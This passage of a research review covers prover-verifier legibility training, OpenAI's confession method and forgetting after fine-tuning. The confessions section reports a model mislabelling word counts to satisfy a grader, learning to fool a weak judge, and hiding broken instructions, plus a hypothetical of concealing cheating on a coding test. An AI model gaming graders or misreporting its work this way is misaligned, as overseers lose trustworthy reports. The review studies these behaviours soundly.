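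The most important cause may be that the prover has to find the answer in the same text that the verifier scores. It can't abandon a wrong approach and try another without making the solution harder to check. Any model that writes its explanation before its answer has this problem, but it matters more when training changes how the explanation has to look. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the trade-off may be too pessimistic for this reason.

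The result also depends on the verifier's size. Training went much the same way with verifiers between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's size, measured by pretraining computation. A verifier 1/10,000 of the prover's size made training unstable and produced weak provers whose text was hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover produced accurate provers, but their solutions were also hard to follow. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have fixed the problems at both extremes. They also used different stopping rules for different kinds of training and only one set of problems, so the 20-point gap is best treated as specific to this setup.

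Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for a similar trade-off in 12 openly available reasoning models. They gave small models the first part of a larger model's reasoning and measured how often the small models could finish the problem correctly. Across 84,396 passages of reasoning, more accurate models tended to produce reasoning that was less useful to the small models (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12 for usefulness.

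That pattern has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for the usefulness of its reasoning. Across the 12 models, the correlation between overall ranks for accuracy and usefulness is only about −0.17. The models also differ in developer, size and training data, so the comparison can't show how much accuracy any one of them would lose by becoming more legible.

### A separate translator

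Kirchner and colleagues suggest using two models to remedy the lack of private working space. One could reason in whatever way gives the best answers, and the other could turn that reasoning into a solution people can check. Kim and Lee built a system like this and called it a decoupled prover-verifier game.

Their solver is a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained with a reward only for correct answers and then froze. The translator starts as another copy of the original Llama 2. It receives the problem and the solver's working, and rewrites the working as a clear solution. The verifier is a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

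The translator again plays one of two roles. In the faithful role, it has to keep the solver's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In the sneaky role, it has to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and it is given the correct one so that it can avoid it. Kim and Lee also loosened the definition of completeness. The verifier still has to accept the solution when the answer is correct, but the answer no longer has to be correct on every problem. This is more realistic, since a model can write checkable solutions to the problems it solves and still get others wrong.

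Kim and Lee tested the models on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The solver's scores with and without a translator differ by one problem. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which is reassuring but not surprising, because its prompt contains that answer and an instruction to end with it. As with a frozen recommender, the design rules out most of the possible loss. The result shows that the translator copies answers reliably, even after eight rounds of training in which it also learned to argue for wrong ones.

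The last row is a reproduction of the original method. Its tax is 35 points, compared with the original 20, but the two experiments differ in many ways. Kim and Lee used different models, a different reinforcement learning algorithm and a different loss for the verifier. They also gave the sneaky prover the correct answer to speed up training, and stopped after the fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's scores. The reproduction supports the finding that a tax exists, since a gap of 35 points on 1,024 problems can't be due to the choice of problems. It is weak evidence of how large the tax would be for a stronger model.

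Kim and Lee's study also leaves open whether two models are necessary. In the decoupled system, the solver reasons at length before the translator starts writing, whereas the single prover had to write the graded solution straight away. Kim and Lee caution that this missing reasoning could have been another main cause of the legibility tax. Testing this would require letting a single model reason privately before it writes a solution for the verifier to score, an experiment they leave for future work. If such a model reached about 57%, the missing reasoning would be the cause of the tax, and a developer could avoid it without training a second model.

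### Were the translated solutions easier to check?

The evidence for legibility is much thinner than for accuracy. Kim and Lee did no study with people. They report that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, and that the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first to find convincing wrong solutions. This suggests the verifier became harder to fool, but a small language model's judgement is only a stand-in for a person's.

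Their printed example raises doubts about even the small improvement they describe. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total, which is 168. Before training, the translator's solution was wordy but included every step. After eight rounds, the translator wrote that 42 books were borrowed yesterday and 126 today, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps but gave the answer as 126. Neither solution includes the step a reader would need to tell which is right.

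One example can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates a risk. A model rewarded for solutions that a verifier approves may leave out a step the verifier doesn't need, even if a person would want it.

The reward also does little to make wrong answers look wrong. When the solver's answer is incorrect, a faithful translation with an above-average verifier score gets a penalty equal to the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average. A translation with a below-average score gets a fixed penalty of 2. Kim and Lee compared only four translations at a time, so none could score more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. A faithful translation with an above-average score therefore always gets a smaller penalty than one with a below-average score. This situation is common, since the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. The verifier is trained to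 reject wrong answers, which counteracts this, but Kim and Lee don't report how often it still accepts them.

### Confessions

Two models cost more to run than one, and a separate model may lack information about what the first one did. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI describes an attempt to separate the two jobs within a single model. The model gives its main answer as usual. It then receives a further message prompting it for a confession, a report on whether that answer followed the instructions.

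The confession lists everything the answer was supposed to do, assesses whether it did each thing, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, apparently to convince a grader that it had complied, but it labeled the 11-word first sentence as having 12. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

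OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, then one of its most advanced models, to write these reports. Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model had nothing to confess. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to report 22% of its violations. OpenAI says that most of the missed cases came from confusion, caused for instance by ambiguous instructions, and not from an attempt to mislead.

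The method depends on rewarding the answer and the confession separately. OpenAI judges the main answer on many things, including correctness, helpfulness and safety. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score affects only the training of the confession.

An example with invented numbers shows why separate rewards matter. Suppose a model cheats on a coding test, and its answer earns a reward of 1 if nobody notices. An honest report earns another 0.5. If the developer reads the report before scoring the answer, confessing reduces the answer's reward to 0, so the model earns 0.5 by confessing and 1 by staying silent. Training would then teach it to hide the cheating. With separate rewards, the answer earns 1 either way, so the model earns 1.5 by confessing and 1 by staying silent.

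OpenAI trained a model with a weak judge that it could learn to fool, and used equally weak judging for its confessions, in which it reports its own violations. As training went on, the weak judge scored the model's answers higher, while a stronger judge scored them lower. Over the same period the confessions became more honest, until the model admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a false account that a judge will accept.

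True accuracy fell in that experiment because the researchers had deliberately given the model a faulty reward for its answers, not because it learned to confess. Accuracy would presumably have fallen without any confessions.

### Separate rewards with shared weights

Like any explanation written after the answer, a confession can affect accuracy only through the weights that produce both. Rewarding the answer and the confession separately removes any incentive to write a worse answer in order to improve the confession, but training on confessions can still change later answers by accident.

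A little calculus makes the difference clear. Let J_answer be the model's average performance on main answers and J_report its average performance on confessions. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change to the weights improves performance fastest. If a training step of size η improves the confessions, its effect on the answers is approximately

change in J_answer ≈ η · (∇J_answer · ∇J_report)

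The dot product is positive if the two tasks call for similar changes to the weights, negative if they call for opposite changes, and zero if the changes are unrelated. Separate rewards keep the score for one text from counting toward the score for the other, but they don't make the dot product zero.

Training a model to state its confidence accurately, a simpler kind of report, can conflict with training it to answer correctly. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves this for an overconfident model whose confidence is at least somewhat higher when it is right. Making correct answers more probable also raises the model's average confidence, because correct answers tend to be the confident ones. But improving its calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, requires lowering its confidence, so a training step that improves accuracy works against one that improves calibration.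 The proof covers only the direction of a small training step, so it does not show how much accuracy a model would lose over a whole training run.

In practice the loss can be small. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method that trains a language model to reason, answer and then state its confidence as a number, rewarding it for both correctness and calibration. Calibration improved substantially, and the model stayed about as accurate as before on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question. A confession is longer and covers more than a confidence score, so neither result shows how confession training affects a model's answers.

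In its announcement, OpenAI mentions a control model trained in the same way but without confessions. This is the equivalent of a label-only baseline and the right comparison for this question, but OpenAI does not report how the two models' main answers compared. The announcement therefore gives no evidence on whether confessions lowered performance or left it unchanged. OpenAI also used relatively little computation and data for this training, and a longer run would change the weights more.

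A developer could rule out any effect on the answers by putting the confession training in a LoRA adapter and switching it on only after the model has answered, so that the answers come from the original weights. The confessions would come from a slightly altered version of the model, and the developer would have to test whether they were as accurate as those from a model trained in the usual way.

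## What fine-tuning does to abilities outside the task

A model can keep its score on the task it was trained for and still lose other abilities, such as solving maths problems, following instructions or refusing dangerous requests. After fine-tuning, language models usually lose a modest share of what they could do, but a few lose one ability almost completely. The size of the loss depends heavily on the learning rate, which developers often choose by checking performance only on the new task. Most research on these losses concerns fine-tuning in general, so applying it to explanation training requires some inference.

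### From small networks to language models

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in small neural networks in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to prevent it, because its loss measures performance only on the new examples.

Small transformers still lose earlier abilities when they learn new tasks. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-million-parameter model to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and then to add modulo 1,000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

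Large pretrained models rarely lose all their other abilities when fine-tuned, but they can lose one almost completely. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two models of three and four billion parameters on seven tasks each, then tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points, 55 rose by at least three, and 41 changed by less than that. Most of the drops were under 10 points. But when Qwen3.5-4B was trained on medical exam questions, its accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. Its medical accuracy rose, so testing only on medical questions would not have revealed the loss.

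### Counting the answers a model loses and gains

The usual measure of forgetting, the change in a model's average score, hides some losses because newly correct answers cancel them out. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) object that knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They instead compare the model's answers before and after training, question by question. They define forgetting as the share of questions the model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and backward transfer as the share it got wrong before and right afterwards.

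Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 700 right both before and after training, but 100 correct answers have become wrong (10% forgetting) and 100 wrong ones have become correct (10% backward transfer). Average accuracy hasn't changed, even though 200 of the answers have.

Some of those changes are luck. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so 300 wrong answers imply about 100 lucky ones. To correct for guessing, Harmon and colleagues subtract

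(1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

from both measures, where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies before and after training and k is the number of options. In this example the correction is 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 3%, which leaves 7% forgetting.

That correction is probably too small. It assumes that a lucky guess becomes wrong at the model's overall error rate, here 30%. But a model that guesses again on a question it still can't answer is wrong 75% of the time. If it guessed on the same 400 questions both times, about 75 answers would go from right to wrong by chance. The corrected figures may therefore overstate both forgetting and gains by the same amount.

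Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. The table gives the range of overall results for each kind of training, as a percentage of all questions after the correction.

| Kind of training | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Further pretraining on maths (one model) | 12.9 | 6.3 |
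| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training of base models | 5.4–21.4 | 6.7–15.4 |
| Reasoning training on small datasets, after instruction tuning | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training on large datasets | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

Most of these models forgot less than a tenth of the questions, and many gained more than they lost. INTELLECT-2 forgot the least, losing 1.3% and gaining 1.4%. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training barely changed it, so these figures suggest how much change to expect from random variation in a strong model's answers. OpenMath2, a maths model, forgot the most, losing 28.8% and gaining only 4.2%.

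Some of the largest losses come more from how models format their answers than from what they know. Models trained heavily on code sometimes put their answers inside Python programs or gave a number when the test required a letter. Several coding models appeared to forget far more when given a chat-style prompt than when first shown a few worked examples. These failures still affect users, but a better prompt may fix them without retraining.

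### Changes in behaviour

Counting correct answers misses changes in how a model behaves when it still knows the answer. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines forgetting as any systematic change that makes a model less capable, less reliable or worse to use. Its test suite draws on 28 benchmarks and covers what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default (including how long its answers are and which requests it refuses), and how reliably it follows instructions and required formats.

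Thede and colleagues trained seven models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on mixtures that included legal or medical data. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 16.4% lower than the original model on multilingual tests, but 0.4% higher on a broad knowledge test and 0.7% higher on a test of following instructions. Anyone who ran only the last two tests would have missed the multilingual decline.

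Instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on prompts paired with responses, caused the most forgetting. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two responses, caused much less. In a comparison with matched training conditions, the average change was −12.7% for instruction tuning and −2.7% for DPO. When DPO followed instruction tuning, it often restored part of what the model had lost.

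The model family mattered too. The table shows average percentage changes after instruction tuning on the legal mixture.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |
| Coverage of relevant information | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
| Length of answers | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |

Qwen looks stable here, but it was vulnerable to losses in other languages. Larger models were not consistently less vulnerable than smaller ones. Replacing the legal material with general instruction data made some losses smaller and others larger, so the legal material was not the main cause.

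Whether a change counts as harm depends on the use. A law firm, for example, may want shorter answers. On tasks that lacked necessary information, Gemma's rate of attempting an answer fell by 54.9% because it refused more often, which can be the right response. Losing coverage or failing to keep track of earlier turns in a conversation is harder to defend. Llama's scores for the latter fell by 16.6%.

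Thede and colleagues used the same training settings for all models and domains. That makes the results easier to compare, but it leaves open how much a better choice of settings would have reduced the losses from instruction tuning.

### Lower learning rates

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) varied the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each update. They found that settings with nearly the same gain on a new task can differ enormously in how much the model forgets.

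In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned to choose software tools and fill in the right arguments. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 64, its accuracy on this task rose from 41.2% to 67.4%, but its average score on six other benchmarks fell from 65.0% to 54.3%. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16, tool-use accuracy reached 66.3% and the other benchmarks averaged 63.5%. The second run therefore scored about one point lower on tool use, or one question on a 97-question test, and more than nine points higher on the other benchmarks.

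Smaller batches help at low learning rates because they give the model more updates in the same number of passes through the data. The extra updates made up for much of the reduction in step size without causing noticeably more forgetting.

Developers usually pick the settings that score best on the new task. Joshi and colleagues instead added the gain on the new task to the change in the average score on nine other abilities, and picked the settings with the highest total. For supervised fine-tuning on chemistry questions, choosing by the new task alone raised the chemistry score by another 2.2 points but lowered the average score on the other abilities by another 7.1 points.

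Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished runs with catastrophic forgetting from the rest, so a developer has to test the old abilities directly. A small sample of them may be enough. On all three tasks, testing only general knowledge, maths and refusal of harmful prompts led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine categories.

Most of the forgetting appeared on tasks where the model had to write a response. At the highest learning rate, scores on code, maths, instruction following and safety fell by about 20 to 49 points on average, depending on the task and training method. Scores on benchmarks that only required choosing among fixed options fell by 3 to 8 points. This fits the behaviour of the coding models, which still gave correct answers but in the wrong form.

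Low learning rates worked better on some tasks than on others. Ordinary fine-tuning could raise scores on US bar exam questions by 23.3 points, but only with a 9.9-point loss on other abilities. With settings that kept that loss under three points, scores rose by 7.3 points.

### Learning rates that follow the loss

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, found a similar limit when a model had to memorise new facts. They taught models the biographies of 200 invented authors and tested them with multiple-choice questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's score from 53.5% to 83.5%, but lowered its scores on four general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points. A small fixed learning rate reduced that drop to 1.5 points, but the model reached only 65.8% on the new facts.

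Their alternative, FINCH, changes the learning rate during training. They prove that, for a simple form of gradient descent and under some smoothness conditions, the forgetting caused by one update is at most

C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The same learning rate therefore risks more damage when the loss is high, as it usually is early in training. FINCH sets

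η = η₀ / √L

where η₀ is a number the developer chooses. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. In practice, FINCH uses a running average of the loss and caps the learning rate, so that it doesn't grow without limit.

FINCH brought Qwen3-4B to 83.3% on the invented biographies, with an average gain of 0.1 points on the general benchmarks. Summed across two models and three tasks, the average changes on those benchmarks came to −3.9 points with FINCH and −61.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B still became worse at stating how confident it should be after training with FINCH, though less so than after ordinary fine-tuning.

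The proof gives an upper limit on forgetting, so it doesn't show that this schedule is the best. The comparison also favors FINCH somewhat. Prashant and colleagues chose the settings for ordinary fine-tuning by its accuracy on the new task, a practice Joshi and colleagues warn against. A fixed rate between the two they report might have done better than either.

Training time also helps reconcile the two studies. Marek and colleagues found that when the learning rate is low, halving it roughly doubles the number of updates a model needs to reach the same loss. So a low rate can look ineffective when the model hasn't trained long enough. But when Joshi and colleagues added a third pass through the chemistry data at low rates, the model improved slightly but still didn't match the best results from higher rates.

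### Reinforcement learning

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) argue that models forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate text from another source. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs, so the training text stays close to what it already writes. On this view, training on such text helps the model keep its earlier abilities.

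Joshi and colleagues reran four of the comparisons by Chen and colleagues with Llama models. Their reinforcement learning method was GRPO, which has a model write several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. Each cell of the table gives the change on the new task, then the average change on five other tests, both in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Supervised, high learning rate | Supervised, lower learning rate | Reinforcement learning |
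|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| 8 billion, following instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| 1 billion, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| 1 billion, following instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning looks much worse than reinforcement learning at the high learning rate, but most of its disadvantage disappears at the lower rate, so the choice of settings explains much of the original difference. Reinforcement learning still preserved the smaller model's other abilities better at both rates, and it led to more learning in two of the four comparisons.

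These results don't show that the two methods are equally safe. Joshi and colleagues report only one reinforcement learning configuration for each comparison, so they may have missed better ones. It's also unclear whether reinforcement learning is less sensitive to its settings, which would be a practical advantage even when careful supervised training can match it.

Other evidence is mixed. Harmon and colleagues saw similar patterns of forgetting after both methods and grouped the two together, although their models also differed in data and starting point. Thede and colleagues tested GRPO on medium-sized models in the legal domain. They found that GRPO caused about as little forgetting on average as DPO, but that some models became noticeably less reliable at following instructions and formats.

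### Self-distillation

Self-distillation fine-tuning, another method from Shenfeld and colleagues, tries to get the benefit of a model's own outputs without needing a reward. A model, the student, answers a training prompt without seeing the example answer. A second copy, the teacher, does see it. At each token of the student's text, the teacher gives its probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. The loss is

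Σ KL(teacher ‖ student)

summed over the tokens that the student wrote. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's, so both improve together.

Joshi and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry, tool use and the bar exam. They chose the settings for both methods by the combined score. The figures are percentage-point changes from before training.

| Model and task | Ordinary: new task | Ordinary: other abilities | Self-distillation: new task | Self-distillation: other abilities |
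|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, chemistry | +34.6 | −1.4 | +37.0 | −3.2 |
| 7 billion, tool use | +28.5 | −2.8 | +28.5 | −2.1 |
| 7 billion, bar exam | +23.3 | −9.9 | +26.7 | −5.4 |
| 14 billion, chemistry | +26.5 | −1.3 | +29.8 | −3.1 |
| 14 billion, tool use | +7.6 | −1.6 | +6.9 | −2.0 |
| 14 billion, bar exam | +19.9 | −5.3 | +24.6 | −3.0 |

On chemistry and tool use, neither ordinary training nor self-distillation is clearly better overall. On the bar exam, models of both sizes learned more and forgot less with self-distillation. Maths accounted for the largest part of the difference in forgetting. The smaller model's maths score fell by about 19 points after ordinary training on bar questions, compared with two after self-distillation. Its instruction-following score fell by about 23 points with either method.

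Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but still caused severe forgetting at the highest ones. It took about 1.9 times as much compute, because the student has to write each answer before learning from it. Joshi and colleagues tried twice as many settings for self-distillation, so they were more likely to find a good one.

### What LoRA protects

Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning and also learns less, but later experiments don't always show the same trade.

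Abro and Tahir's results are the most favorable to LoRA. On the benchmarks that full fine-tuning had damaged, LoRA avoided about 86% of the loss and kept about 95% of the accuracy on the new task. However, it had almost none of the unplanned gains that full fine-tuning brought on other benchmarks. LoRA gave weaker protection in Prashant and colleagues' experiments. It learned the invented biographies nearly as well as full fine-tuning, but its average loss on the general benchmarks was 7.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 5.3 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 9.6 and 9.0 for full fine-tuning.

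In one experiment, Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on general web text and then fine-tuned it on maths. LoRA learned less and forgot more. They used the same low learning rate for every method, which may not have suited LoRA, so the result is best read as a counterexample to the idea that learning less always means forgetting less.

LoRA's rank r, the width of its two small matrices, partly controls the trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. Thede and colleagues found that higher ranks improved legal performance but increased forgetting. Abro and Tahir cite work by Shuttleworth and colleagues suggesting that forgetting may occur because LoRA can add strong new directions to a weight matrix, nearly at right angles to the original ones. In that work, weakening those directions after training reduced forgetting.

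LoRA's most dependable protection for a model's other abilities is that a developer can switch the adapter off and get the original model back. If the developer can tell which prompts need the new skill, they can use the original model for everything else.

### Replaying old data

Replay mixes examples of earlier abilities into the new training, so that the loss no longer ignores them. Marek and colleagues write the objective as

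L = L_new + λ · L_replay

where λ sets how strongly the model has to preserve its old behaviour. The replay loss can be the ordinary loss on old text or a KL penalty, which keeps the new model's predictions on that text close to those of the original. Either way, the replay text should resemble whatever the developer wants to protect.

Few developers have a published model's pretraining data, but the model can generate a substitute. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the start-of-text marker, it produced text resembling its pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

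Ordinary fine-tuning on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, improved the model's Verilog but lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. Adding a KL penalty on text the model had written itself almost eliminated that drop, and using a public text collection instead worked equally well.

When Marek and colleagues used the ordinary loss on the public collection instead, the model forgot more than with no replay. They suggest that the ordinary loss made the model learn another body of text, whereas the KL penalty only trains it to keep its predictions the same. So replay is safest when the target is the model's own earlier output.

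In experiments with small English models learning Spanish, replay also allowed much faster training at high learning rates, without the forgetting that such rates normally cause.

A model with little capacity left may lose some of its existing abilities when it learns new ones. Marek and colleagues trained two models of about 6 million parameters each, one on about 20 tokens per parameter and the other on about 17,000. The first then learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The second was close to the limit of what it could store, and could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. It is uncertain how close today's heavily trained models are to that limit.

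### Repair after training

The simplest repair for a model that has already forgotten something is to average its weights with the original model's, but the evidence that this works is inconsistent. In Abro and Tahir's experiments, averaging reversed 76% of the damage. In Prashant and colleagues' experiments, it increased the average loss on Qwen3-4B from 9.6 to 15.7 points. Harmon and colleagues tried several ways of merging two models. None reliably reduced forgetting, and one merged model began repeating words without ever answering.

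Abro and Tahir's method, Spectral Unforgetting, restores only part of the original model. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and use singular value decomposition to split the difference into components ordered by size. They assume that a few large components carry the new skill and that the many small ones are noise from training on random batches. For a square matrix, the method keeps components larger than about 2.86 times the median and discards the rest. It then adds the remaining components to the original weights.

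This repair needs no data or further training, only copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning. Across the 14 fine-tuned models, it reversed 81% of the damage on average, kept 73% of the unplanned gains and retained 97% of the accuracy on the new task. In the case where maths accuracy had fallen to 1.1%, it recovered about 88% of the loss, which puts the repaired score near 82%.

The repair also restored some safety behaviour. One Llama model refused 88.0% of harmful requests before training on pronoun puzzles and 75.5% afterwards. The repair raised the refusal rate to 84.0%.

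Abro and Tahir scored each repaired model on how well it balanced its other abilities against the new task. Their method scored highest on six of the seven Qwen models and tied on the other, but simple averaging scored highest on four of the seven Llama models. Their method can also fail if a useful skill is spread over many small components, because it removes these along with the noise.

*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attaches a small side network, which reads the model's internal activations and adds a correction just before the model predicts each token. A gate value between 0 and 1, computed from the prompt, sets how much of the correction to apply. It should be near 1 for general questions and near 0 for the specialised task, where the fine-tuned model already does well.

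Training a side network for every fine-tuned model would take a lot of compute, so Tang and colleagues built another network that generates them. It compares the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's on 150 general prompts. From the differences, it produces the side network and its gate in a single step, without any examples from the specialised task. They trained it on side networks and gates they had already trained for other models with the same starting weights.

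The tests covered two base models, each fine-tuned with LoRA on three tasks that the generator had not seen. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' average score on the specialised tasks. These percentages may overstate how much lost ability the repair restored, because the side networks learn from labeled general questions and some of the improvement could be new learning. The method is worthwhile only for someone who maintains many versions of one model, since the generator learned from nine repaired models.

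### How far the results apply to explanations

None of these seven studies compared the same model trained with and without explanations. Applying their findings to explanation training is therefore an inference, although two of them studied a similar kind of training.

The bar exam data used by Joshi and colleagues contained 1,501 questions with explanations written by another model. With ordinary fine-tuning, this task caused more forgetting than the other two at both model sizes. The explanations may not be the cause, because the tasks also differed in subject, number of examples and the learning rate that worked best. Training a second model on the same questions with only the answers would separate the effect of the explanations from these other differences.

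Harmon and colleagues tested reasoning models trained on long passages of reasoning written before the answer. Those trained on small datasets forgot between 2.6% and 7.7% of the questions and gained at least as many on average, so training on long written reasoning doesn't have to cause severe forgetting. These results also lack a comparison with models trained only on answers, and reasoning toward an answer differs from justifying one.

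When a model that already works is fine-tuned to explain its outputs, explaining is the new skill and the original task is one of the abilities at risk. Including the correct answer with the explanation in each training example can protect the original task, because the model keeps training on it. Ross and colleagues also added label-only copies of examples to their training data, which strengthens this protection by acting as a form of replay. A dataset of explanations alone doesn't provide this protection, but a KL penalty for departing from the model's original answers would be a reasonable substitute.

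The learning rate probably matters too. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that student models became less accurate at maths after training on a teacher model's solutions, and that the drop was smaller when the student made fewer updates. If the same is true of explanation training, a comparison at a single learning rate could show a drop in performance that a lower rate or fewer updates would have avoided. A fair comparison would tune the settings separately for the model trained with explanations and the one trained without them, and judge those settings on the original task as well as on the explanations.
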